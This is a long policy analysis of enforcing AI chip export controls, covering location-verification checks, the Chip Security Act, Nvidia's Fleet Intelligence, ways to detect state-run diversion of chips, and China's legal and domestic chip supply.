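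Return requests work on chips still in crates, so they cover the period before installation that a timing check misses. They also need very few chips. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 imports really had gone elsewhere, ten random requests would have had a 99% chance of including a missing chip. A network might still meet the short deadline for a single chip, since a courier could fly it from southern China to Kuala Lumpur within a day. A request for 20 chips at once would be harder to meet, especially if the network had sold them to several buyers who would have to shut down servers to give them back. The staff would also have to power up the returned chips, because a good replica with the right label might otherwise pass.

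### What the checks cost and what BIS can run

The landmark network is the cheap part of location verification. Avellar and Grunewald's upper estimate is $12.5 million a year, which is about the cost of 400 chips at the Super Micro price, or a day and a half of the alleged spring shipments. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. The result depends on how they modelled a system that nobody has run at scale, but it held across a very wide range of assumptions.

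CSET also judged each type of check on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. Feldgoise would use inspections mainly to follow up on leads from timing checks.

BIS is weakest at that follow-up. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for it in the 2027 fiscal year, which they say would not close the gap. BIS's export filings show how many chips a company has received over time but not how many it still has on site. If BIS kept a registry of one million chips abroad, ordinary breakdowns alone would produce about 4,500 non-reporting chips a year, or nearly 90 a week. Most would probably need only a phone call and a returned part, but someone has to separate them from the suspicious ones.

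Avellar and Grunewald would give much of this work to exporters and to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no such accreditation system exists yet. Exporters already know their customers and could react fastest, since they can withhold the next delivery themselves. But they lose a sale each time they do, which is a reason to have someone else check their decisions.

### The Chip Security Act

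The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its defence bill 219–206 on 22 July, while the Senate's version was stalled, MeriTalk reported. In the autumn, negotiators had still not settled whether the final law would include the Act. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in their version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

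Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic declarations by an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
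- a timing check using a trusted landmark server
- some other method that gives "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, which makes sense because an American cloud company and a new reseller in Malaysia don't present the same risk. This flexibility also means that the Act could produce a check anywhere between the five-week and six-month cases. The Act does not specify how often checks must happen or set a deadline for a chip's first report.

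The text also leaves other important parts optional. Commerce "may" keep a record of each chip's location and user, and would struggle to spot non-reporting chips without one. The duty to report failures has weakened with each version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the 2025 Senate bill would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Under the committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement for chips whose location the mechanism cannot confirm, but under the June amendment it "may include" one. The amendment also allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, which would lengthen the response time.

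Rehman raises a good practical objection to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare, so at least some visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman also criticizes the timetable. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the mechanisms, and the newer texts give it a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

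The June amendment specifies that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any physical change to the chip. This rules out the disabling timer as part of the Act and leaves the first round of checks dependent on the keys and firmware that chips already have. The later assessment would have to estimate the cost of defeating the checks at scale, a figure nobody has yet published.

Supporters have presented the Act mainly as a way to keep chips from the Chinese military, an argument that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). A location check may be less effective at that than at limiting frontier training. The Chinese universities and institutes in the C4ADS study bought only 56 restricted chips, and a five-week delay would let through more than 150 times as many.

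### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has its own location check, called Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025 the company described it as a software agent that customers install to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. The agent can estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, and Nvidia planned to introduce it first on Blackwell chips.

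A customer who wanted to divert chips could decline to install the location software. Nvidia has begun to address this by making the software a condition of doing business. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in November 2026 that new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November Nvidia said it would also require some non-American cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software, with the results available for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

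Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Still, the new requirement describes customers like Megaspeed, and such a rule might have exposed a gap in its inventory while it was still buying. The front company in the Super Micro case bought through a server maker, so the rule might not have applied to it. Nvidia could cover such purchases by comparing the chips that report to Fleet Intelligence with every serial number it has shipped, including those in servers that other companies built.

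The Act and the Nvidia requirement would affect the four tiers differently:

| Diverter tier | Chip Security Act, if Commerce requires timing checks, a registry and reporting | Fleet Intelligence, as announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale smuggler | Identifies the last registered owner after the chip has gone | Little effect, since it covers certain cloud companies |
| Organised network | Limits what each front can buy before sellers cut it off | Reaches fronts that pose as AI cloud companies, and may miss those that buy servers elsewhere |
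| Private end buyer | Interrupts supply and raises prices, but leaves installed chips working | Same effect on a smaller share of its supply |
| State | Interrupts supply only where the state relies on the same networks | Little effect |

If Commerce chose only periodic declarations and made reporting optional, the left-hand column would look much more like the right-hand one.

### Industry's objections

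In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted differently in private technical discussions, saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia now requires some customers to use a tool that estimates location, so it is hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible. The association's claim that the requirements are untested is better supported, because nobody has shown how often a compulsory check across many countries would fail chips that had not been diverted.

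Critics also worry that any new way to contact a chip gives attackers another way in. An October 2026 incident partly supports this concern. The security firm Lava found a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, another Nvidia monitoring tool, that let an outsider crash the monitoring. Nvidia fixed the flaw with an update. Many operators had also left the tool open to the internet, where anyone could see chip models and device identifiers. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that Lava found 32 B300s this way at internet addresses located in China. Lava cautioned that such addresses can mislead and that its finding did not establish an export violation. A location check that only signed a challenge could expose less, but engineers would still have to build and maintain it carefully.

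The June amendment weakens the CAIS Action Fund's assurance that location data would stay with companies, because Commerce could demand the information it needed to record every chip's location and user. The group is more convincing when it argues that data centres kept offline for security could use on-site audits instead of timing checks. That exception needs care, because a diverter could also claim to run an offline site.

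Because distrustful customers might buy elsewhere, the amendment provides for an annual assessment of foreign competitors. It also allows Commerce to waive the requirements, but only after concluding that its other export powers have not solved the problem. Commerce would also have to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, so a buyer in a country that now faces restrictions might gain access by accepting a check. It is hard to know whether that access would outweigh the loss of trust until a country has been offered the exchange.

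Nvidia's more basic objection is that smuggling is "a nonfactor". A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the diversion in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and tiny beside China's domestic computing power. That figure covers only cases prosecutors have brought to court. Epoch AI's median estimate, which also allows for undiscovered cases, is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, though the margin of error is very wide.

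The hardest objection to answer is that a chip's correct location doesn't show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It would pass a location check in either case. Controls on remote access, which Nvidia says it is already applying under new Commerce rules, would have to address the second case.

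## Whether a state's diversion is large enough to be noticed

A state that gathered 165,000 H100s for a training run of Grok 4's size would leave traces, including about $5 billion of orders and a site drawing about 250 MW of electricity. Foreign governments would probably notice some of these traces. But the clearest ones appear in the countries the chips pass through, and many appear too late to stop a 100-day run. A state that only wanted to train a model like Kimi K3 would need about a twentieth as many chips and could probably gather them unnoticed.

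### Tolerating, buying and running a diversion

A state can tolerate a grey market in diverted chips, buy from it, or run the diversion itself with its own agents and money. This affects the design of a location check, because a state that runs the diversion can use its telecom networks and laboratories to fool a landmark server, while a state that only tolerates smuggling gives the smugglers no such help.

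China lets vendors resell restricted chips openly, which is good evidence that it tolerates the trade. *China's Secret AI Race* (2025), from the investment site GuruFocus, reported that developers in the Xinjiang region planned in July 2025 to install more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips across more than 30 projects. That is about 70% of the number of H100s needed for a Grok 4 run, but fewer than 4,000 per project on average. The plans don't show that the chips arrived, and GuruFocus doubted that the builders would carry out the plans smoothly.

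The evidence of state buying is firm but covers very few chips. C4ADS traced 56 chips to universities and institutes, most of which have government ties. That is about 0.03% of the chips a Grok 4 run needs. The procurement records don't show whether anyone above the universities knew how the sellers had obtained the chips.

There is little public evidence that the Chinese state has run a diversion, and no government agency appears among the alleged diverters on Epoch AI's list. The closest lead is Megaspeed, which C4ADS says imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Those ties would be equally consistent with state direction and with private investors who have Chinese customers. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because an intelligence service would probably work through private brokers. A ministry could turn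 an ordinary smuggling ring into a state operation by promising to buy everything the ring delivered.

### Missing chips, trade records and unusual orders

A loss of 165,000 chips would be far too large to explain as broken hardware, because it is about 37 times the number of breakdowns a regulator would expect in a year from a registry of one million chips. The regulator would see the loss at the next check or when the deadline for a first report passed.

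The registry would miss chips that left before it existed, including the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate of past smuggling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international AI agreement, gives a rough upper limit on how many chips might be hidden worldwide. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced so far, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave at most about a million chips unaccounted for. These chips are of many types, but there are about six times as many of them as in a Grok 4 run.

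A treaty could close part of this gap. MIRI, an American institute that studies AI risk, proposes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that governments locate and start tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day an agreement begins. American export officers cannot do this inside China.

Trade records take longer to reveal a diversion. The comparison of Chinese and Malaysian figures came nearly nine months after the last shipments it covered, and it showed a gap only because China had recorded servers that Malaysia had not. A state running the diversion could close the gap by telling its customs officers to record the servers as something else. Trade records are therefore better at exposing private smugglers whom a state merely tolerates than a diversion the state runs itself. ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't settle how much computing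 power China has without monitoring cloud providers and their customers, and hopes the government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

Unusual orders can give the earliest warning, because sellers see them before any chip ships. At about $30,000 a chip, 165,000 chips cost roughly $5 billion. A state could divide that among front companies, but it would need at least 42 of them to keep each one's orders below $120 million, the size of the order that led Nvidia to inspect one broker's customer. Each front would need directors, bank accounts and a believable reason to buy AI servers. Large orders sometimes go through anyway, as the alleged $2.5 billion of Super Micro purchases suggests.

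Orders for other equipment are weaker evidence. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report predicting that foreign buyers will wait longer for Chinese-made transformers and generators, which would be a sign that China was quietly keeping them for its own data centres. But a worldwide boom in data-centre construction would also lengthen waiting times, and the equipment for one 250 MW site would barely affect them.

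### The electricity a diverted cluster needs

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has 200,000 GPUs and an expected capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including servers, network switches and cooling. At the same rate, 165,000 H100s would need about 250 MW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, also arrive at about 1.5 kW for each H100. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use 1.3 kW, and Koopmanschap and Barten round it to 1 kW. Those figures would put the same cluster at about 215 MW and 165 MW.

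Electricity use falls quickly as the training run gets smaller. The last column below uses Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that satellites reliably detect undisguised data centres above about 10 MW.

| Run, completed in 100 days | H100s | Power at 1.5 kW each | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro pre-training | 3,100 | 5 MW | Probably not |
| Kimi K3 | 7,900 | 12 MW | Borderline |
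| 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 50 MW | Yes, unless disguised |
| Grok 4 | 165,000 | 250 MW | Yes, and hard to disguise |
| Frontier run in mid-2026, if growth continued | 830,000 | 1,250 MW | Yes, and very hard to disguise |

Newer chips need less electricity for the same work. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at about 1.6 times a year, so after two years a run of fixed size would draw about 39% as much power. The computation used in the largest runs has grown faster, at about fivefold a year. A state would therefore become easier to notice each year if it tried to match the frontier, and harder to notice if it tried to reproduce the best model from a given year.

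An investigator with a utility's records would look for a load that stays high and flat day and night, since most commercial buildings use less power at night. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, refrigeration plants and some factories show the same pattern. They cite 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest using up to 500 MW. A foreign government is unlikely to get a Chinese utility's records, at least openly.

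A state could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart think covert generation on this scale may be possible, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. Gas turbines are cheaper but easy to see from the air. In April 2025 an aerial survey of xAI's Colossus data center found 35 turbines, although the company had permits for only 15.

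### Whether a 250 MW site would stand out in China

A site with 165,000 H100s would be one of the largest in China. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. Strider itself estimates the country's projected capacity at more than 750 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second), well above the official goal of 105 EFLOPS by 2025. In 16-bit arithmetic, 165,000 H100s supply about 165 EFLOPS. If Strider's figures use the same arithmetic, the site would exceed the official goal and equal about a fifth of the projected total. An average site would have about 3 EFLOPS.

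Outsiders would therefore very likely see it. They have already seen Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which is about four-fifths as large and appears in the satellite study as a typical large data hall. But seeing a large data centre isn't evidence of diversion, because its owner can say that the chips are domestic or that Nvidia sold them legally, and satellite images can't show the chips inside. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges this limit, though it thinks analysts can still make broad estimates of capacity.

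Research on hidden data centres is of limited use to an export officer, because most of it concerns proposed treaties under which an undeclared data centre would itself break the rules. Under export controls, a company may build as large a site as it likes and fill it with legal chips. A state could put diverted chips in another hall of the same site, where they would add to the electricity use but need no secret building.

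### What satellites can find

A data centre is recognisable from the air mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a facility with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 MW of heat, which requires rows of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so cooling towers beside a small building are suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-chip cluster fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioners.

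Their main test of this is an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained known data centres that nobody had tried to hide. The success of a nationwide search would also depend on the rate of false alarms. If a program scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1%, analysts would have 10,000 buildings to rule out.

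Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if a state is trying to conceal them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They don't estimate the probability of finding such a site. A training run of Grok 4's size would exceed 100,000 H100e at one site, but each site would be within the range if a state divided the run among five halls, each with 33,000 H100s and drawing about 50 MW. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some sites are too obscure for its searches to find, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. The halls would have to be at least about 10 km apart, because Epoch AI generally treats closer buildings as one data centre.

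Many chips can sit in buildings that public researchers have not identified, even when nobody is hiding them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites in Epoch AI's database hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million chips. Epoch was looking only for very large facilities, and a government could find more with spy satellites and intercepted communications.

Satellites are more useful for following a site that analysts already know about. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and images show the foundations, roof and cooling equipment appearing in turn. Images can also reveal false claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

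Estimates of a finished site's size are rough. For Colossus, a count of the cooling equipment gave 200 to 500 MW. At 1.5 kW per chip, that would be 133,000 to 333,000 chips. Epoch AI warns that its cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

A state could also build somewhere less visible, such as underwater. Teague and colleagues calculate that a 200 MW underwater cluster would warm the sea surface by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation, if the current were faster than about 0.17 metres per second. The cluster would need 75 to 100 sealed pods and an undersea power cable, which probably only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Large runs also need frequent hands-on repairs. They conclude that hiding a cluster in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier.

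### Looking for an empty building abroad

Evidence from electricity use may be more useful at the site where the chips are supposed to be. Suppose a buyer has defeated the timing check with a reusable attack, so that every diverted chip still appears to answer from Malaysia. The registry would show nothing wrong, but the declared data centre would be using less electricity than its registered chips need, by 250 MW if 165,000 H100s were running in China instead. Malaysia's utilities could see this from their own meters, and its government has more reason to share the figures than China's does.

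Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 chips, which would need about 204 MW at 1.5 kW each. The 86,000 that Nvidia had catalogued would need about 129 MW. The 75 MW difference would be obvious on electricity bills, but it is smaller than the error in a cooling estimate from satellite images. Images would work better if nearly all the chips were gone. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that an on-site inspector who finds a building that could not house the chips sent there has probably found a violation, even without a list of serial numbers.

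Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images, says that one it published of a Texas bitcoin mine, with 3.5-metre pixels, shows activity in the cooling systems and substations. That is the company's own claim about a large, well-known site. A diverter could also fake activity by running cheap heaters, but he would have to pay for the electricity, and a visitor would find the heaters.

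### People who know about the chips

Diverting 165,000 chips takes many people, including brokers, truck drivers, bankers and the technicians who install more than 20,000 servers. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices are involved and how loyal they remain. National intelligence agencies can act without the monitored country's consent, but their evidence is hard for outsiders to check.

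The effect of numbers can be sketched with a simple formula. If each of n people has an independent chance p of revealing the operation in a year, the chance that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 500 people has a 0.1% chance of disclosing the diversion, the probability P that at least one does is about 39%. With 2,000 people, P is about 86%. If each person's chance is 1%, P is above 99% with only 500 people. These rates are invented, and real disclosures are not independent, because a state can screen its staff and frighten all of them at once. MIRI applies similar reasoning to a distributed training network, which would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of hidden sites.

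A potential whistleblower also has to know that the chips are diverted and think it matters. A technician who installs Nvidia servers in a Chinese data centre is breaking no Chinese law and may not know how they arrived. People outside China, such as customs agents in Malaysia, freight company employees in Singapore and sales staff at server makers, are more promising sources. They know more and risk more by staying silent, because they can go to prison and prosecutors can offer them leniency.

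### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspections can miss secret activity when they cover only declared places. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early system relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald cite as one reason it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later adopted a "state-level approach", in which inspectors consider everything they know about a country's nuclear capabilities and adjust their checks to fit.

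A location check has the same weakness as the earlier system. It can confirm that every registered chip in Malaysia responds from the right place, but it gives no information about chips that never entered the registry. Avellar and Grunewald make the same point about remote inspections, which they say should be part of a system designed to detect evasion, not just to confirm what companies declare.

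Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because a country can secretly make its own uranium or plutonium but not Nvidia chips. Production runs through TSMC, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need. A registry that started at the factory would include each new chip before anyone could divert it. A state could then hide a diversion only by making the diverted chips appear to be working normally or broken. The comparison with Iraq better fits the chips that have already gone to China, which no such registry covered.

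In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with intelligence agencies searching for anything unregistered. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain, and think this would not prevent control of the most powerful models. Their conclusion is less reassuring for export controls if a few thousand chips can train a model like K3.

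Under the state-level approach, analysts could check whether a country's total purchases, electricity use and published models are consistent with each other. Cunningham's estimates of how many chips DeepSeek and Moonshot needed are a small example. If a Chinese company released a model that required far more computing power than all its known chips could supply, analysts would have reason to look for chips they didn't know about, but only after the training run had finished.

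### What exposure costs a state

A state that tolerates or runs diversion can deny it, and once the chips are inside its borders no foreign court can take them back. Its suppliers are more exposed, because the United States can arrest brokers who travel, ban sales to front companies, and press Malaysia or Singapore to search cargo. How well these measures work depends on how early the United States learns of the diversion.

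| Signal | When it could appear | What other governments could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual orders | Before the chips ship | Refuse the sale |
| Construction of a very large site | A year or more before it opens | Look more closely at its likely suppliers |
| Chips missing from a registry | At the next check or first-report deadline | Stop further sales to the owner |
| Idle declared site | Months after delivery | Inspect the site and stop further sales |
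| Mismatched trade records | Nine months or more after shipment | Prosecute intermediaries and tighten permits |
| Insiders and intelligence | At any time | Depends on what the source knows |

A state whose diversion is noticed might lose more than its suppliers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes chip tracking mainly to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For great powers, it relies on deterrence. A state that discovered a rival making a dangerous bid for AI dominance would threaten to sabotage that bid, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking the rival's data centres. If that threat were credible, the discovery of a diverted cluster could stop a training run even after the chips had arrived.

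The threat is hard to believe for a training run the size of Grok 4's. American companies have already done runs that large, and few governments would risk a war to stop another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that defining the thresholds for escalation is a problem with no clean technical solution.

Governments must also decide how much doubt they can accept before acting. An article in War on the Rocks describes the nuclear test-ban talks, in which each side's number reflected a political judgement about acceptable uncertainty rather than a calculation by seismologists. The talks failed to ban all tests, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground ones. Washington would face a similar judgement over an unexplained 75 MW in Malaysia, where punishing the wrong company could damage relations with a government whose help it needs.

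### When the volume gives a state away

Large diversions are easiest to detect when a state is in a hurry and depends on few suppliers. At the pace of the alleged Super Micro shipments in spring 2025, one route would supply about 14,500 H100e a month and would need just over 11 months to supply 165,000 H100e. A complete registry would show that chips were missing within weeks, and a seller who reacted promptly could close the state's only route long before it had enough chips.

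Spreading a diversion over many routes makes it more likely to be noticed but harder to stop. Suppose a state uses ten independent routes, each carrying a tenth of the chips, and investigators have a 25% chance of finding any one of them (Epoch AI's median for the share of smuggling that investigators find). The chance that all ten stay hidden is about 6%. But investigators would find only two or three on average, and the others would still deliver three quarters of the chips. If the state expected those losses, it could order 220,000 H100s to end up with 165,000. This calculation assumes that finding one route doesn't help investigators find another, which is too favourable to the state if the routes share brokers, banks or customers.

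A state could also hide the volume by collecting chips slowly, but how much the delay matters depends on its goal. If it took two years to collect enough chips for a run of Grok 4's size, it would have only a twenty-fifth of what a frontier run needed by then, assuming the fivefold annual growth continued. A state that only wanted to train a model like K3 could import 7,900 H100s over two years, or about 41 servers a month. Those imports would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary grey market, and the finished cluster would draw about 12 MW.

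## Where a state can get computing power without diverting chips

China could probably train a model of Grok 4's size without diverted chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.3 million H100e that had not been smuggled, enough for eight such runs at once. Chinese companies also rent roughly as much computing power abroad as smugglers have brought into the country, and a rented chip in Malaysia passes every location check. How much location checks slow frontier training therefore depends on what the buyers of smuggled chips would use instead.

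### What a stopped chip is worth

The effect of stopping a diverter is smaller than the number of chips stopped:

computing power lost = chips stopped × (1 − r)

Here r is the share of the blocked chips that buyers replace from other sources. If a check stops 100,000 H100e and the buyers replace 80% of them, the country has a net loss of 20,000 H100e. A government can raise r by telling companies to pool their chips. A start-up with no import permit and no allocation of Huawei chips may be able to replace very few.

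Grey-market prices roughly indicate how good the substitutes are. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000, or $112,000 a chip) in mainland China at the end of October 2026, three times its price a year earlier. Nvidia had planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 a chip, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. CNA got the grey-market price from only one person, but buyers would be unlikely to pay four times the official price if they could easily get something as good.

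Higher prices also make it worth spending more to defeat a location check. A laboratory attack costing $50,000 a chip makes little sense for a $30,000 chip, but costs less than half of what an H200 now sells for.

### Legal H200 sales

The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and better memory. The United States barred its sale to China until December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved customers. The resulting rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to US customers, and requires Chinese buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States and incur a 25% tariff on the way.

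*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by then. If all the approved chips were as fast as an H200, they would be enough for five Grok 4 training runs.

Beijing has restricted these purchases more tightly than Washington has. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that firms with US approval held off buying after guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips and wanted companies to buy domestic ones. In July, according to a report that CNA cites, officials told companies they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and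 should favour Chinese chips for inference. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more H200s waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that sales were modest. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October across the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s. The Hong Kong stockpile would have cost about $16 billion, so either Nvidia had not recorded most of it as sales in that quarter or CNA's two sources overstated it.

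In mid-November Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. The stockpile still matters because Beijing could let it in at any time. A location check would find no diversion if the chips went to the buyers that Commerce had approved.

### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main domestic alternative. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, a Grok 4 training run would take about 275,000 910Cs.

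Huawei has trouble making that many. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the tools for its most advanced processes, and Huawei's planned 2026 chips have a lower rated speed than the 910C. The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, which the United States restricted in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacks memory. Grunewald expects output to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, as the Chinese company CXMT makes more HBM. Location verification does not apply to loose memory, which has no key to sign a reply, so someone who smuggled HBM to Huawei would avoid the check.

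The only shipment figure for 2026 comes from a weak source, Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman who opposes new chip laws. It says Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of the year, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The earlier figure exceeds SemiAnalysis's estimate for all of 2025, so the two sources are probably counting different things. If all 572,000 were 910Cs, they would supply about 343,000 H100e, but the true figure is probably lower because accelerators include weaker models.

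Some Ascend sites are large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If Colossus 2 reached the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch projected for July, Horinger has about 77,000, just under half of what a Grok 4 run needs.

### Grunewald's forecast against events

Grunewald's median forecast for 2026 is about 320,000 B300s (90% interval 150,000 to 600,000), or 800,000 H100e. It does not count rented chips.

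| Source | Share of forecast | H100e | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | About 60% | 480,000 | Roughly 89,000 sold in the quarter to late October; about 600,000 held in Hong Kong |
| Huawei Ascends made in China | About 25% | 200,000 | At most 343,000 in the first half |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies | About 15% | 120,000 | No public count for 2026 |

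The proxies in the last row are front companies that order Ascend parts from foreign factories. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

Legal imports seem to have fallen far short of the forecast. If China received only 89,000 H200s and the other two sources matched the forecast, the total would be about 409,000 H100e, or 164,000 B300s, near the bottom of Grunewald's interval. If Beijing released the whole Hong Kong stockpile, the total could rise to about 1 million H100e, well above his median. The release could add five times as much computing power as he expected from smuggling and proxies combined.

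### Training runs with and without the smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total stock of about 2 million. This is consistent with a separate Epoch estimate that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, since sales through 2025 came to about 20 million H100e. The table divides the stock, and several versions of the 2026 supply, by the 165,000 H100s needed for a Grok 4 run. It counts all of Grunewald's 15% as smuggled, which overstates the smuggled share.

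| Case | Total H100e | Smuggled | Runs with smuggled chips | Runs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 1,980,000 | 660,000 | 12 | 8 |
| 2026, as Grunewald forecast | 800,000 | 120,000 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 2026, with only 89,000 legal H200s | 409,000 | 120,000 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| The same, with Huawei at its upper limit all year | 895,000 | 120,000 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
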